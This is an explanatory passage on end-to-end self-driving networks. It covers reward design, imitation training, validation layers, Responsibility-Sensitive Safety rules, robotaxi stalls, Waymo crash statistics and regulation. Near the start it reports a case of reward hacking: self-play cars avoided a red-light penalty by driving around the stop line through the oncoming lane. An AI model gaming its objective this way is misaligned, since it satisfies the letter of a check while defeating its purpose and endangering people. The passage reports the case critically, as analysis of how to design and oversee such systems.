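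A complete reward has many more terms. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a policy by self-play, in which copies of the policy drive among one another without human examples. The policy receives the positions of nearby objects and road lines instead of camera images. Each car earned 0.25 points for reaching a waypoint, and waypoints were about five seconds apart. At the highest weight, a car that collided at 10 metres per second lost 2 points, as much as it earned from waypoints in about 40 seconds, and its run ended. The penalty for crossing a red light was up to 1 point. Smaller terms covered comfort, lane position and whether the car kept moving.

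The team gave each car its own random weights, and these influenced the driving. Cars with a collision weight below 0.1 took part in 49% of the collisions, although only about 19% of randomly chosen pairs would include such a car.

Cars were penalised for running a red light when they crossed a line that covered only the lane entering the intersection. Some avoided the penalty by driving around the line through the oncoming lane. This manoeuvre accounted for 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the team inspected in the CARLA simulator. The cars were maximising the reward as written, a failure known as reward hacking.

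The policy also had no reward for stopping at stop signs, because the map did not distinguish them from the far more common yield signs. In 117 recorded violations, it generally stopped only when another vehicle was approaching, and in 14% of them it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. When it tried to pass a stationary vehicle and met an oncoming car, it and the oncoming car sometimes both braked and remained stuck.

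Sisask and colleagues would like to reward cars for yielding properly, but have not found a general way to determine whether a car has yielded. This supports Elluswamy's point that good driving is hard to write down. The reward also does not fully determine the result. An earlier system, Gigaflow, had very few red-light violations, and Sisask and colleagues believe its reward was very similar to theirs.

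### Adding penalties and mistakes to imitation

Developers can keep training on human examples and add penalties for bad behaviour that the examples don't show. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) did this at Waymo with about 60 days of expert driving. Its network planned from a top-down drawing of the road, the traffic lights and other road users. The network got stuck behind parked cars or hit them when it was trained by imitation alone.

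For each square of the drawing, the network estimates how likely its own car is to be there. One penalty adds up these estimates for the squares occupied by other road users, so an estimate of 0.3 on a square occupied by a parked van adds 0.3. Expert drivers hardly ever hit anything, so a network that stays close to their paths almost never incurs this penalty and learns little from it. The team therefore added mistakes to the training data by shifting the car by up to half a metre in the middle of a recorded path, turning it by up to 60 degrees, and fitting a smooth path back to the original. Some of the new paths hit other vehicles or left the road, so they incurred penalties that the network could learn from. The altered examples counted only a tenth as much as real ones, so that the network would not learn to swerve.

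For a random half of the examples, the team also switched off imitation and trained the network on the penalties alone. In 20 simulated approaches to a parked car, the resulting network collided in 10%, while all the earlier versions collided in about half. It also recovered every time it started out of position on a curve, while the version trained by imitation alone never did.

The final network had a new fault, though. In two of 20 runs behind a slow car, it tried to pass too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road. A version trained with half the weight on imitation, rather than none, did better in this situation. On recorded driving, the final network predicted the expert's path less accurately than the plain imitation network did, so a team relying on that test would have kept the imitation network even though it drove worse.

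Waymo's later paper *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) combined imitation of more than 100,000 miles of city driving with reinforcement learning from simple rewards, and reduced failures in the most difficult scenarios by over 38%. In *PerlAD* (2026), a planner that learned speed control by imitation alone often collided or never left the starting point. Reinforcement learning markedly improved its score.

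Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation when the policy works from camera images. *OPTED* (2026) attributes this to the very large number of training steps and the need for the simulator to render new images at each one. DAgger takes less computation, using a teacher trained on object positions to correct a camera-based student. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) did this with Gigaflow as the teacher. On HUGSIM, a closed-loop driving benchmark, its student scored 14.6 points higher than one trained by plain imitation.

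Drivers who take over from the car provide another kind of correction. In *Improving While Deployed* (2026), a deployed network succeeded in 70.87% of difficult simulated scenarios. Imitating the takeovers raised this to 75.30%, and a method designed to learn earlier reactions from them reached 81.60%. In one scene, the old network braked at 2.5 metres per second squared and hit a pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder, at 3.8. From 10 metres per second, those rates give stopping distances of 20 and 13 metres. Optimising against predefined objectives worked slightly better when the car met oncoming vehicles but helped little in other scenarios, so the takeovers evidently contained information that those objectives lacked.

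Left turns remain difficult. *Lao Siji* (2026) retrained openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in closed-loop simulation. Left turns scored lowest of eight scene types, and in nine of the ten front collisions during them, the car hit crossing or oncoming traffic. Across all scenes, the team knew the human driver's timing for 35 collisions, and in 31 of them the car was ahead of the human, by a median of two seconds. The teacher's rule for keeping pace and a minimum speed in the software, both meant to keep the car from driving too slowly, may have contributed, but the team did not test either separately.

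### When a repair damages other behaviour

Correcting one behaviour can change another. Suppose an internal feature has the value 1.0 at stop signs and 0.6 at yield signs, and the network brakes in proportion to it. With a weight of 0.5, braking is 0.5 at stop signs, which is too weak, and 0.3 at yield signs, which is right. Training on full stops raises the weight to 1.0. The car now stops properly at stop signs, but its braking at yield signs has doubled to 0.6, which a driver behind may not expect. A large network can learn to separate the two signs, but only if the new training data include enough yield signs.

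Catastrophic forgetting occurs when new training overwrites old skills. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that developers should be able to fix a repeatable mistake immediately without harming overall performance, and they call end-to-end systems "an engineering nightmare" in this respect. Their evidence came from language models, but similar effects appear in driving. In *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), further training on a dataset built around collisions brought virtually no improvement and slightly worsened a network's overall driving. Adding an input that estimated collision risk raised the network's driving score by 14%.

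*Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that reinforcement learning after imitation can cause policy drift, in which the network moves away from what it learned from people. It proposes training with imitation and reinforcement learning in parallel. *SPACeR* (2025) notes that policies which maximise a reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with human drivers, so it rewards the policy for staying close to a model of human driving. That would probably make the car easier for others to predict, but it also brings back some of human drivers' common but incorrect habits.

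Former Tesla employees told Reuters that each software update improved some behaviours and worsened others. Screens in their office showed the distance driven between interventions, and one former employee said it went "up and down like the stock market". Reuters did not publish the figures, which could also vary with where people drove. But the account is consistent with the mixed results expected from retraining.

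Correcting one local fault can also take a lot of work. The Information's *How Tesla Used a San Francisco Neighborhood to Improve Its Driverless Technology* describes Teslas that hesitated at left turns in San Francisco's Sunset District. Tesla sent dozens of test drivers there and issued quick software updates to their cars. With handwritten software, an engineer might have started by adjusting the minimum gap in traffic that the car needs to make a turn.

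To fix the hypothetical red-light error, developers could add recordings in which the vehicle ahead leaves on a turn arrow and the car behind it waits. If nearly all the new examples show waiting, the network may learn to hesitate when the car's own light turns green. The developers would need to test the network on turn arrows, on green lights, and in ordinary queues, where following the vehicle ahead is correct.

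### Simulators and automated critics

Such checks need many closed-loop runs. Suppose a repair raises the failure rate at yield signs from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. In 1,000 simulated approaches, developers would expect one failure before the repair and two after, a difference that chance could easily produce. In 100,000 approaches, they would expect about 100 and 200, which is clear evidence that the repair did damage. Nobody can watch that many runs, so developers have to automate the judging as well.

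Waymo uses a model it calls the Critic to search its driverless trips for poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives and trains the driving model on them. The Critic checks in simulation whether the new version still has the fault, and Waymo releases that version only after a separate safety review. The company gives no figures on how many faults the Critic misses or how often retraining fails to fix a fault in simulation.

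A simulator can miss faults if its traffic is too cooperative. Sisask and colleagues trained each car among copies of itself, then tested 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, where a human driver would expect the other car to wait. When the team hid the stop lines, the outcome changed in only one encounter. The cars had learned to avoid one another without using the stop lines, a fault that a count of collisions would have missed.

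A critic that learns its standard of good driving from ordinary drivers may approve a rolling stop for the same reason that the network performs one. Waymo builds its driving model, simulator and Critic from the same underlying model, which makes them efficient to develop together but means they could share the same flaws. Developers can avoid this for clear rules, such as those on full stops and red lights, by measuring the car's speed and position directly. They have no such measurement of whether a gap was large enough or a wait too long, so someone has to check the Critic's learned judgement.

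## Checking the planned path before the car follows it

Retraining may stop a car from following other vehicles through red lights, but nobody can be sure it has worked for every intersection. Some developers therefore add a validation layer, a separate system that checks each planned trajectory and can block it. If the layer works, it keeps the car at the line when the network plans to cross on red, even if nobody knows why the network made that plan.

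### From the plan to the fallback

Designs differ, but a typical layer does the following each time the network plans:

1. It calculates whether the car can physically follow the path. Turning with a radius of 10 metres at 10 metres per second takes a sideways acceleration of 10²/10 = 10 metres per second squared, more than ordinary tyres can provide.
2. It predicts where other road users could be over the next few seconds and checks whether the path comes too close to any of them.
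3. It compares the path with traffic law, for example by checking whether the car would cross a stop line while the signal for its lane is red.
4. If the path passes, the car follows it. Otherwise the layer substitutes a fallback, such as another candidate trajectory, braking to a stop or pulling over.

In December 2025, Waymo described a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies the trajectories its driving model generates. To allow this check, the model also outputs objects, their attributes and parts of the road layout in a readable form. In August 2026, Waymo added that the layer is "AI-based" and acts as a "hard backstop" when a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo doesn't say in either post how many trajectories the layer blocks or what the car does instead.

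General Motors has a similar design. In *Compound AI*, Agarwal (2026), GM's director of onboard autonomy, describes "guardrails" that test trajectories against physics, the drivable space and safety margins. GM's network also outputs readable tracks of other road users and a map, which the guardrails can use. Agarwal considers this structure essential. He writes that guardrails make an otherwise opaque end-to-end network safer, but that it remains hard to inspect and validate.

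### A following distance anyone can recalculate

Mobileye's rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), were published by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS is a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. They argued for it partly on the grounds that "if an autonomous vehicle kills someone, we need to know the reason". The rules do not depend on how the planner works, so they can also check a learned planner.

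The simplest rule sets the distance a car must keep from the vehicle in front. In slightly simplified notation, the minimum is

d = max{0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)}

Here v is the rear car's speed and u is the front car's speed. The rear car may take up to the response time ρ to start braking, and may accelerate at a rate of at most a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

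Suppose both cars are travelling at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The minimum distance is then 7 + 0.25 + 28.1 − 12.25, or about 23 metres.

If the gap becomes shorter than that, the rear car has half a second to respond and must then brake at 4 metres per second squared or harder until the distance is safe again. If the rear car is standing still, it must not set off. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which starts at a safe distance and always responds this way will never hit the vehicle in front, as long as that vehicle does not brake harder than B or reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a later case study, formally verifies the safe-distance rules and states the result for cars travelling in the same direction as a theorem.

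The proof holds only if the front car never brakes harder than the value chosen for B. With B = 6, the minimum distance falls to 19 metres, but a front car that brakes at 8 can then cause a collision. If the rule allowed for a front car that could stop instantly, the car behind would have to stay 35 metres back, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this distance would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set these values.

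An engineer can repeat the whole calculation from a log. If the layer blocked a plan because the gap was 20 metres and the rule required 23, the engineer can explain everything about that decision except how the car measured the distance and the speeds. RSS also considers every other vehicle separately and applies the strictest resulting limit, so the log can show which vehicle caused the block.

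### Right of way as a calculation

Keeping a safe distance would not have prevented the red-light error in the invented example, because the pickup was pulling away. Preventing it takes a rule about priority. In RSS, a route with a green light has priority over a route with a red one. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also say that "right of way is given, not taken", so a driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the intersection if there is enough room to stop.

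Wang, Fernandez and Stiller, in *Learning Safe and Human-like High-level Decisions for Unsignalized Intersections*, work this out for intersections without traffic lights. They call the area where two routes cross a conflict zone. A car without priority must always be able either to stop before the zone or to pass through it safely. It can pass safely if one of two conditions holds:

- When it enters the zone, the vehicle with priority is far enough away to stop before the zone by braking gently.
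- It will have left the zone at least half a second before the other vehicle could arrive, even if that vehicle speeds up.

The same test works for a car waiting to turn left on a plain green light. Suppose the van is 90 metres away at 15 metres per second, the car enters the van's lane after two seconds, and the whole turn takes five seconds. If the van could accelerate at 2 metres per second squared up to 20 metres per second, it would arrive after 4.8 seconds, so the car might not clear the lane in time. But if the van keeps its speed, it is still 60 metres away when the car enters its lane, and could stop by braking at 15²/(2 × 60) = 1.9 metres per second squared. That is below a gentle-braking limit of 2, so the car may go. If the van had started 60 metres away, it would have to brake at 3.75, which is above the limit, so the car would have to wait.

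The half-second margin is based on how people drive. Wang and colleagues write that a margin of zero would be enough for safety, but that drivers with priority might then feel endangered. They examined 4,057 recorded crossings and found that 81.4% of drivers left more than half a second.

The program imitates human drivers only in choosing how the car approaches the intersection. The car can brake normally, brake late in case the way clears, or brake early to show that it is yielding. For each option, the program simulates 500 possible continuations and measures eight features, including progress, comfort, risk and the effect on other road users. It then adds up the features, using weights learned from 20,240 moments of human driving. An engineer can read those weights directly, which would be impossible with the millions of weights in a large network.

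In simulations of an intersection with very poor visibility, a car that always used normal braking averaged 5.33 metres per second and had to brake hard in 2.5% of cases. Always braking late raised the average speed to 5.86 metres per second, but the car had to brake hard in 30.3% of cases. With the learned choice, the car averaged 5.66 metres per second and had to brake hard in 7.3% of cases. This suggests that imitation can be useful within limits that people have written down. However, this system starts from a detailed map and a list of road users, so it avoids much of the opacity of a network that works from camera images.

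### Errors that the layer shares with the network

Wang and colleagues assume that the car perceives its surroundings reasonably correctly. A layer that enforces a rule about red lights likewise has to know that the light is red, and which lane it applies to. What it would do in the invented red-light case depends on where it gets this information:

| Cause of the error | Layer uses the driving network's reading of the signals | Layer has its own, correct reading |
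|---|---|---|
| Network missed the red light | Approves the plan | Blocks it |
| Network took the turn arrow for its own signal | Approves the plan | Blocks it |
| Network detected the red light but followed the pickup | Blocks the plan | Blocks it |

A validation layer works well against causal confusion when the right information is available, but it is much weaker against perception errors.

Suppose a network plans to run a red light once in 10,000 approaches, and the layer misses one such plan in 100. If the two fail independently, the car runs one red light in a million approaches. But if half the network's errors come from a misread light and the layer relies on the same reading, all of those plans get through. The car then runs about one red light in 20,000 approaches, so the layer has only halved the number of violations. (The rates are invented.)

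Waymo calls its validation layer independent, but its December 2025 post lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the outputs of the same decoder that generates the trajectories. The layer may also use other sources, but Waymo does not say. At GM, the readable tracks and map come from encoders that the trajectory generator also uses.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recommend at least two independent subsystems for detecting any object. This works well for a van, because radar can find one that the cameras have missed. It works less well for traffic lights, because neither laser nor radar can confirm that a light is red. Waymo lists detecting the colour of traffic lights as a strength of cameras. A second camera with a separately trained network would help, but low sun could dazzle both cameras at once.

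### What happens after a veto

When the layer blocks a bad plan, the car has no plan to follow. This hardly matters at the stop line, where the car can stay where it is. Halfway through a left turn, however, braking may leave it in the van's path, and completing the turn may be safer even if the original decision to go was wrong. The layer therefore has to block the turn before the car enters the van's lane, which is why Wang and colleagues test, before the car commits to the turn, whether it can clear the whole zone.

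A layer that only blocks plans also can't make an overcautious network enter a gap if the network never proposes it. And a successful veto can hide a serious fault, as on the test track where backup rules stopped Motional's car for a cyclist its planner had ignored. Developers need to record vetoes and investigate them as failures of the network, even though the car behaved well.

The check may also veto many paths if the network has learned from ordinary drivers. Wang and colleagues found that 17.1% of 11,081 recorded intersection crossings broke their priority rules. A network that reproduced this driving exactly would propose a forbidden crossing about one time in six. Loosening the rules' limits to match human habits would lower this share but also weaken the protection.

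Another objection, from Wang and colleagues, is that abrupt interventions by a safety layer placed behind a learned policy break up the car's movements and make it drive worse. In their system, the learned part chooses only how to approach the intersection, and the car passes through only when the rules allow it. This avoids many vetoes, but developers must define the options in advance.

Strict rules can leave a car stopped indefinitely. Where buildings or parked cars hide the crossing road, the car must allow for a vehicle approaching just out of sight, and from the stop line its sensors may never cover enough of the road to rule one out. Wang and colleagues therefore let the car creep forward at 1 metre per second, even into the conflict zone, until it has a better view. They regard this as compatible with RSS but offer no proof, and a car that is vetoed after creeping out is left standing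 in the path of other vehicles.

### Driverless cars that stopped in the road

San Francisco officials documented dozens of cases in which driverless cars stopped unexpectedly and held up traffic in the months before August 2023, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. During the city's power cut in December 2025, some Waymo cars stood still while waiting for a person to confirm that they could cross a dark intersection. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said that such cars are often programmed to stop when uncertain, and "if you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem".

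At a January 2026 hearing before California's regulator, a Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company did not disclose how many cars had stalled.

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo's cars became stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing. The traffic may have trapped them, so this is weak evidence of excessive caution. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) adds that one car with passengers drove over a lit firework, so no check stopped it in time. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there in November after several cars caused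 traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets. Stopping before deep water is sensible, but the cars still blocked the road.

None of these accounts attributes a stop to the validation layer rejecting a trajectory. But they show how much disruption a fallback can cause when many cars use it at once, whatever triggers it.

Elon Musk wrote that Tesla's robotaxis "were unaffected" by the power cut, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk takes dig at Waymo after San Francisco blackout*. Tesla later told the regulator that its service was more reliable because it had several layers of human supervision. Electrek points out that those layers included drivers in the cars. The comparison with Waymo therefore shows the value of having a driver on board during a power cut, but not whether an end-to-end network would have crossed the dark intersections safely by itself.

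One of Wang and colleagues' rules forbids a car to enter an intersection if the vehicle ahead could stop just beyond the conflict zone, because the car might then get stuck and block the intersection. In dense traffic, the car may have to wait at the line for a long time. It would still obstruct traffic there, but more safely than inside the intersection.

### How far the layer itself can be explained

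Waymo says that its checking layer enforces "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws" but uses techniques such as reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI". It does not specify which parts are learned. This matters because a fixed limit gives a clear explanation only if the number compared with it is also clear.

A veto for too sharp a turn is easy to explain, because anyone can recalculate the sideways acceleration from the planned path. A veto for a predicted collision is harder to explain. The log might show that the layer predicted the van would reach the conflict zone after 4.8 seconds, but if a neural network made that prediction, the engineer still has to find out why it predicted that time. If another network scored the overall risk at 0.7 and rejected the plan because the limit was 0.6, the logged score explains no more than the costs that a driving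 network assigns to its candidate trajectories.

Even a checking layer made entirely of written rules explains why a plan was blocked better than why the car followed one. If the layer blocks a plan, the broken rule is the reason the car did not carry it out. If the layer lets the car set off on red, its log shows only that the plan broke no rule, given the layer's information about the light. An investigator can use the log to check whether the layer had the wrong signal, a wrong prediction or a missing rule, but the network's reason for setting off remains unknown.

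Written rules make some of the developer's choices public. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, argue that a company should be open about where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk. Choosing the assumed braking rate B in the following-distance rule is one way of drawing that line. People can object to a value of 6 and demand 8, which they cannot do with a margin that exists only in a network's weights.

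### The case for leaving the network alone

Developers of end-to-end systems object that hand-made interfaces discard information and that rules scale badly. Alex Kendall of Wayve said of his company's car's speed and choice of lane that "none of this is hand-programmed" (quoted in Mollman, 2025, *Telling Elon Musk ‘I told you so’ over Tesla’s autonomous-driving pivot*). Wayve argues that a single network adapts more easily to new cities, according to Understanding AI.

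Waymo accepts much of this. It calls its own earlier collection of specialised models "modular spaghetti" that becomes unmaintainable at scale, and its components now pass each other learned features as well as readable objects. A validation layer doesn't limit the driving network to a short list of objects either, so the network can still use the glow of a hidden car's headlights on a wet road.

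The layer loses information instead if it works only from objects and a map, because these don't include the glow. It must then treat every approach as if a car could be hidden behind the van, so it may block a turn even when the network's input contained good evidence that the turn was safe. A rule against entering the oncoming lane would also stop the car from going around Elluswamy's puddle, and an exception for such cases would be as hard for engineers to write as the original judgement.

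That objection is strong for rules about when a manoeuvre is sensible, but weak for clear limits such as a red light or the grip of a tyre. A layer that enforced only these limits would need few exceptions and cause few unnecessary stops. But the network would still make most decisions about when to wait and which gaps in traffic to take, so the layer would restore control over only part of what the car does at an intersection.

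Waymo's Thirumalai went further, telling Axios that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety standard at the scale at which it operates. Waymo has not published the comparison. Axios also notes that the standards Waymo wants others to adopt favour a company with such a long head start.

Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* presents the August 2026 statement as a rebuke to Tesla, although Waymo named no competitor. Neither article includes a reply from Tesla or Wayve, so the case for those two companies rests on their earlier arguments. Comparing the companies' road records cannot show how much the validation layer helps, because Waymo's cars also have laser sensors, radar and detailed maps. To measure the layer's effect, Waymo would have to run the same driving network in simulation with the layer on and off, and publish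 how many collisions it prevented and how many unnecessary stops it caused.

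## Deciding whether a car that cannot be fully explained may drive

Regulators have to decide whether to allow an end-to-end car on the road although nobody can fully explain why it drives as it does, even with a validation layer. They could require a company to show only that its cars crash rarely enough, or require it to show why they behave as they do as well.

### The case for judging by results

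Society judges human drivers roughly by the first standard. A learner takes a short test, and the examiner does not ask how the learner's brain judges a gap in traffic. After a crash, a driver may say "I thought I had time", but this explanation may be a rationalisation, as may one generated by a driving network.

The best argument for this standard is that people get hurt while everyone waits for an explanation. On its safety data page, Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the distance its driverless cars had covered by June 2026. If that is right, keeping the cars off the road until someone could explain them would have led to hundreds of extra injuries. Waymo also cites a RAND Corporation study, which found that releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

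Requiring an explanation could also favour the more dangerous car. If a modular car with readable logs crashes twice as often as an opaque one, the requirement would favour the modular car even though its logs don't prevent the extra injuries. Doshi-Velez and Kim use similar reasoning when they say that a system needs no explanation if people have validated it well enough in real use.

### The case for asking why

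An examiner can rely on a short driving test because they already know a lot about people. Someone who stops at one red light almost certainly knows what red lights mean, and will probably stop at the next one even if the car ahead drives through. An examiner can't assume the same of a network. The planner in *PlanT 2.0*, for example, steered around roadworks only if there were traffic cones. To predict how a network will handle a new situation, developers need to know what its good driving depended on.

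A fault in a network also affects every car that runs it, unlike a bad human driver, who affects only one. Suppose a network avoids all ordinary serious crashes but always has a serious crash at one unusual kind of junction, which its cars encounter once every 10 million miles. In 270 million miles it would cause 27 serious crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers at the rate Waymo uses. By this measure the network would be about twice as safe as people, even though it injured someone every time it reached such a junction. Investigators would probably spot the pattern after a few crashes, but only if they looked into the causes.

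The public also has an interest in how a company trades risk against speed, and in who bears the risk. Suppose human drivers injure 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians over a given distance, and automated cars injure 30 of each over the same distance. The total falls from 100 to 60, but pedestrians are worse off. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua want society to have a say in such trade-offs, which is impossible if nobody outside the company knows about them. Detailed crash figures would reveal this particular shift, so the public's interest is a reason to publish such figures as well as to explain the network.

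### How many miles a clean record takes

Deaths are the hardest outcome to judge from a record because they are rare. If fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−λn). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Human drivers in the US have a little more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To rule out a rate above one per 100 million, a fleet has to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. If it has one, the distance rises to about 474 million miles, and with two, to about 630 million.

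Even a good car can easily fail this test. A car that averages one fatal crash per 100 million miles has only a 5% chance of completing 300 million miles without one. A car five times as safe would average 0.6 fatal crashes over that distance, so its chance of a clean record is e^(−0.6), or about 55%. So a fatal crash during the test would not show that the car is worse than a human driver.

Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo's total was over 220 million miles at the end of March 2026, and three months later it was 271 million. At about 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would need a year and a half to drive 300 million miles. A company that drives a tenth as many miles would need 15 years.

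Injury crashes show how safe a fleet is much sooner than deaths do. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 38 expected crashes in ten million miles, which is enough for a comparison. But a low injury rate is only indirect evidence about deaths, because a network could handle everyday traffic very well and still fail badly in a rare situation.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

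Waymo has by far the longest public record of driverless travel. It calculates that over 271.3 million miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). They had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about three instead of 58. Waymo does not report deaths separately because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

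Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with NHTSA, and calculates the human crash rate from police records and mileage data for the same areas. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, since a collision between two human drivers involves two cars, and the miles of both count towards the human total. For the whole US, this gives 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, compared with 1.9 crashes. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

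For injury crashes, Waymo raises the human figure further because an estimated 32% are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, which favours the company, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower. The reduction is 71% in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco, mainly because the human benchmark differs. Waymo's own rate is similar in the two cities (0.56 in Phoenix and 0.67 in San Francisco), but the human rate is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco.

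Waymo does count collisions between vehicles at intersections separately:

| Injury crashes | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| All types | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |

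The 96% intersection figure is strong evidence that Waymo's cars rarely make the kind of error that injures people at intersections. It does not cover pedestrians hit by turning cars, because the table lists pedestrians in a separate row. The table also includes crashes caused by other drivers and leaves out wrong decisions that injured nobody. It would not include the car in the invented red-light case or a stalled car that delayed an ambulance, but it would include an injury crash in which someone drove into the stalled car.

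The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars and human drivers in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found that over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The reduction in these reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and the rate in Austin was 4% higher than for humans, though the Austin sample was small. IIHS sorted the crashes independently, but it used crash reports and mileage from Waymo.

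Both comparisons use an average across human drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or distracted. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets in cities with little snow, and doesn't adjust for time of day. It measures a complete system, including the validation layer and remote staff, so it doesn't show how safe an end-to-end policy would be by itself.

### What a software update does to the evidence

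Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and cars change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from its past miles. Waymo, which combines all its software versions in one record, replies that recent miles make up a growing share of the total and that splitting the record by version would leave too little data for each. Researchers also combine data from different manufacturers' systems when they study features such as automatic emergency braking.

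How much of the old evidence still applies after a software change depends on the type of change. Engineers who disable a handwritten function, such as Tesla's rolling stop, can argue that the rest of the software will behave as before, but if they retrain a network, they have to test whether its other behavior has stayed the same.

Suppose a developer releases a retrained network every month, and its fleet drives 17 million miles between releases, about Waymo's recent pace. At Waymo's average rate, the fleet would have about 11 injury crashes a month. An update that doubled the rate would cause about 23, and the developer would probably notice. But Waymo has had only 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, about one every 17 million miles. If an update doubled that rate, the developer would see about two in a month, which could easily happen by chance. After a month without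 a fatal crash, the developer could rule out only fatal crash rates above about 18 per 100 million miles.

Miles driven by earlier releases are still evidence about the developer. If its releases have been safe for years, its way of training and checking them probably works. That is a reason to trust the next release, as long as the developer keeps using the same process and the car keeps driving in similar conditions.

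### The missing record for end-to-end systems

No comparable public record exists for end-to-end systems. US companies must report crashes of automated cars but, according to IIHS, not how far the cars drove or whether a person was driving. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. For 2021 to 2024, IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise and 10 involving cars from Zoox, two other robotaxi companies, but could not calculate a crash rate for either.

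Tesla publishes safety statistics for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but these measure the car and its driver together. A driver who brakes at a red light prevents a crash that a driverless car might have had. Drivers also choose when to switch the system on, so its miles may be easier than average. Tesla attributes a crash to the software only if the system was on within the five seconds before impact, which leaves some crashes out of the count.

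People outside the companies don't have the data to judge end-to-end cars by their results. That doesn't show the cars are more dangerous, but it weakens the argument that a company should be free to use an opaque network as long as its record is good, because the company first has to publish a record that others can check.

### California's freeway restriction

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing its driverless cars on freeways. Six days earlier, three of them had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to get around police cars holding back traffic. A DMV spokesman, quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo said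 the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and paused driverless freeway rides in all its cities.

Waymo's average crash rate could not have revealed this problem, because the comparison with human drivers excludes freeways and a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything does not add to the crash count. Three cars entering the same closure suggests a shared fault, but the public accounts do not explain it. The cars may have failed to detect the closure, or detected it and chosen the wrong path, and Waymo's validation layer did not keep them out.

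The DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May. Waymo took corrective action and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but its cars entered construction zones again.

The DMV restricted Waymo even though its cars had hurt nobody in these incidents, and some passengers may now ride with more dangerous human drivers. But judging the cars by results alone would have meant waiting for a crash, with construction workers at risk in the meantime. The DMV will lift the restriction when Waymo shows that its fix works. Waymo does not have to explain each decision to do this, but unless it knows why the cars entered the closure, it will find it hard to show that this fix will work when the last one did not.

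### What regulators require

In June 2026, the UN body that sets international vehicle rules adopted its first regulations for fully driverless cars, in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

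Under the global version, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers have four main duties:

1. Run a safety management system, meaning an organised process for finding and controlling risks.
2. Test the car in simulation, on a track and on real roads.
3. Write a safety case, a documented argument that the car is safe enough.
4. Monitor the cars after release and report problems.

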